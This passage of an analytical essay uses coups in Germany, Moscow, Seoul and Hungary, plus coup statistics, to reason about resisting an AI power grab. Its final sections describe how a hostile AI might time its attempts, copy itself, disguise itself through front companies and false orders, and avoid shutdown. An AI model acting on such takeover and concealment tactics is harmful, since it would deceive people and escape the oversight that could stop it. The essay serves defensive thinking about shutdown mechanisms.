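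*Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020) quotes Svolik as saying that, given the finding, it should be no surprise that voters failed to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela. Hungary's voters did stop theirs six years later, after a long economic slump, when the alternative was Magyar, a former Fidesz member. His background may have made it easier for conservatives to switch, much as a smaller distance between the candidates does in the model.

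### Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024

On August 19, 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, announced that they had taken charge of the country. They were holding President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and tanks were entering Moscow. But they had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic two months earlier. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament, denounced the coup and called for a general strike. State television showed the scene on its evening news.

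Outside some mining regions, few workers went on strike. But tens of thousands of people gathered around the parliament, and some army units went over to Yeltsin. On the second night, commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building. Three young men died in a clash with armored vehicles nearby. The defense minister withdrew the troops on August 21, and Gorbachev returned to Moscow that night.

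Most of the Soviet Union's nearly 300 million people did nothing during the August 1991 coup, and it still collapsed in three days. The crowd outside the Russian parliament mattered mainly because soldiers would have had to kill large numbers of people to attack the building. The plotters had hoped a show of force would be enough. A more ruthless group might have arrested Yeltsin before making any announcement and found more obedient troops.

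South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The army then banned all political activity, including parliament's. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of parliament demands it, so it was clear that 151 of the 300 members could end it. Opposition leaders called on members and the public to go to the building. Members climbed over fences to get in, while staff blocked the doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted, all against martial law. About three and a half hours later, Yoon announced that he would lift it.

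Special forces had broken into the building through windows, but they did not reach the chamber in time. Their commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting anyone. South Koreans also remembered earlier periods of martial law, including the army's killing of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, so they could recognize what was happening without a long debate.

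Party loyalty limited even this response. Only 18 of the 190 votes came from Yoon's own party, which had 108 members. Four days later, all but three of its members boycotted a vote to impeach him, so too few members voted for it to pass. A second impeachment vote passed on December 14 with 204 votes, four more than it needed. South Korea's parliament could act quickly because it did not need the votes of most of the president's party.

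| Case | Speed | Who could resist | What they did | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapp, 1920 | Overnight | Workers, officials, army | Army stood aside; 12 million people struck | A public call to strike; officials refused to obey |
| Prussia, 1932 | One day | Prussian police, unions | Prepared locally, then went home | High cost of striking; no signal from leaders |
| Germany, March 1933 | Seven weeks after Hitler took office | Parties in parliament | 444 voted for, 94 against | Deputies followed one another under threat |
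| France, July 1940 | Weeks after defeat | Members of parliament | 569 voted for, 80 against | The same, with no clear alternative |
| Hungary, 2010–2026 | 16 years | Voters, courts, other EU states | Delayed, froze funds, finally voted Orbán out | Small legal steps; party loyalty; unanimity rule |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Three days | Yeltsin, Moscow crowds, soldiers | Gathered at parliament; units refused to attack | A visible leader; divided armed forces |
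| South Korea, 2024 | Six hours | Parliament, public, soldiers | Voted 190 to 0 against martial law | A clear rule; soldiers who held back |

In these cases, open and sudden seizures met more resistance than legal ones. The main exception is Prussia, where Papen took power in a single day and met little resistance, but he had a signed decree and the army's support.

### How often coups succeed

A count of all known attempts is a better guide to how often people resist successfully than these seven well-known cases, which are not a representative sample. Historians write a great deal about dramatic failures, and many countries have had seizures of power that foreigners have barely heard of.

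Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared 14 earlier lists with news reports and found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries. In 227 of them (49.7 percent), the plotters held power for at least seven days, which the paper counts as success. The success rate was 33 percent in Europe, which had only 12 attempts, and 56 percent in Asia. A larger registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of about 54 percent.

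Neither figure means that people stop half of all would-be usurpers. Coup leaders who fail risk prison, exile or death, and *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that they therefore act only when they have some assurance of success. Resistance may therefore prevent more coups by deterring them than by defeating them. Suppose 100 groups of officers consider a coup, and resistance would defeat 80 of them. If 60 of those 80 foresee this and give up, 40 groups go ahead and 20 succeed. The recorded success rate is 50 percent, even though resistance or the prospect of it stopped 80 of the 100 groups.

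Powell and Thyne's definition also excludes plots, rumors, and 52 cases in which leaders seized extra power for themselves, so Hungary after 2010 and Yoon's martial law would not count. Of the seven cases above, only the Soviet coup is in their data, where it is recorded as a failure. The success rate could well be higher for leaders who extend their own power, because they already hold office and so have many advantages over outsiders.

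The data also do not show who stopped the failed coups, though it was probably often other soldiers. Powell and Thyne mention Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Soldiers' refusals also mattered in Moscow and Seoul, so popular protest should not get all the credit for defeating coups.

An AI might time an attempt even more carefully than human plotters do. If it estimated its chances well and was willing to wait, people would see only its most dangerous attempts. But an AI that expected to be shut down or retrained soon could have little to gain by waiting, and an individual copy might have little to lose by trying. Such systems could make many clumsy attempts that fail, and each failure would warn people.

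### Rulers who need followers, and AI that may not

Kapp could not run trains or pay soldiers himself, and the Soviet plotters could not storm a building alone, so they depended on other people to obey their orders. Suppose an order to attack a parliament has to pass through five people, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The order has a 33 percent chance of being carried out. That chance rises to 64 percent if an AI that always complies replaces three of them, and to 100 percent if it replaces all five. Real decisions are not independent, because an officer who sees a colleague refuse may find it easier to do the same.

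A hostile AI could make copies of itself that all share its aim. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the few agents that refused to take part did not stop the rest. Agents from different developers might disagree more often. Defenders would have a better chance if power grids, banks and armies did not all rely on one model, and if some orders still needed a person's approval.

At least until robots can do the work, an AI would need people to supply electricity, repair servers and make chips. Those people could refuse to help, just as the central bank refused to pay Kapp's soldiers in 1920. A cloud provider could close the AI's accounts, and engineers could refuse to restore its power. This dependence is the best reason to think that noncooperation could stop an AI as it stopped Kapp.

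But people can refuse an order only if they know whom they are working for. Kapp's officials knew he had seized power because he told them. An AI could rent servers through an ordinary-looking company and pay workers by bank transfer, and those maintaining its machines might think they worked for a data center business. Even police or soldiers could receive false orders that seemed to come from their usual commanders.

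Human usurpers usually have to announce themselves because they want the whole country to obey. Opponents then know that the attempt has begun, and in Seoul the announcement gave members of parliament time to reach the parliament building. An AI that already controlled the machines it needed would have no reason to announce anything. It might act more like Orbán's government in its early years, taking one permitted step after another, or it might stay hidden.

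Defenders' weaknesses apply more directly to an AI power grab. Executives and a government could each wait for the other to act, as the union members in Oberhausen waited for Berlin. Cabinet members could each privately want to shut an AI down but agree to leave it running because nobody wanted to object first. Voters might forgive an AI's excesses if it was helping their party. If an international agreement required every state to consent to a shutdown, one friendly government could protect the AI, as one protected Orbán.

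The South Korean example suggests a partial remedy in which a known number of people can stop the system without unanimous agreement. A company could let any three of its nine senior security staff suspend a model for a day without the chief executive's approval. It would also need a physical way to enforce the suspension, because an AI might ignore such a vote even though the South Korean president felt bound to obey one.

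An AI would also lack the political support that some human usurpers had. The Nazis won 44 percent of the vote in March 1933, Orbán won four elections in a row, and many soldiers and officials shared Kapp's politics. Few people would knowingly support an AI that had seized power by deceit, unless it had first won them over. If its control became visible while it still needed human labor, it might face broader opposition than most dictators have.

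If an AI succeeded, however, its rule could be much harder to reverse. Hungary recovered partly because Orbán still held elections, and Spain's dictatorship began to dismantle itself within a year of Francisco Franco's death in 1975. An AI would not age, and it could train its own successors.
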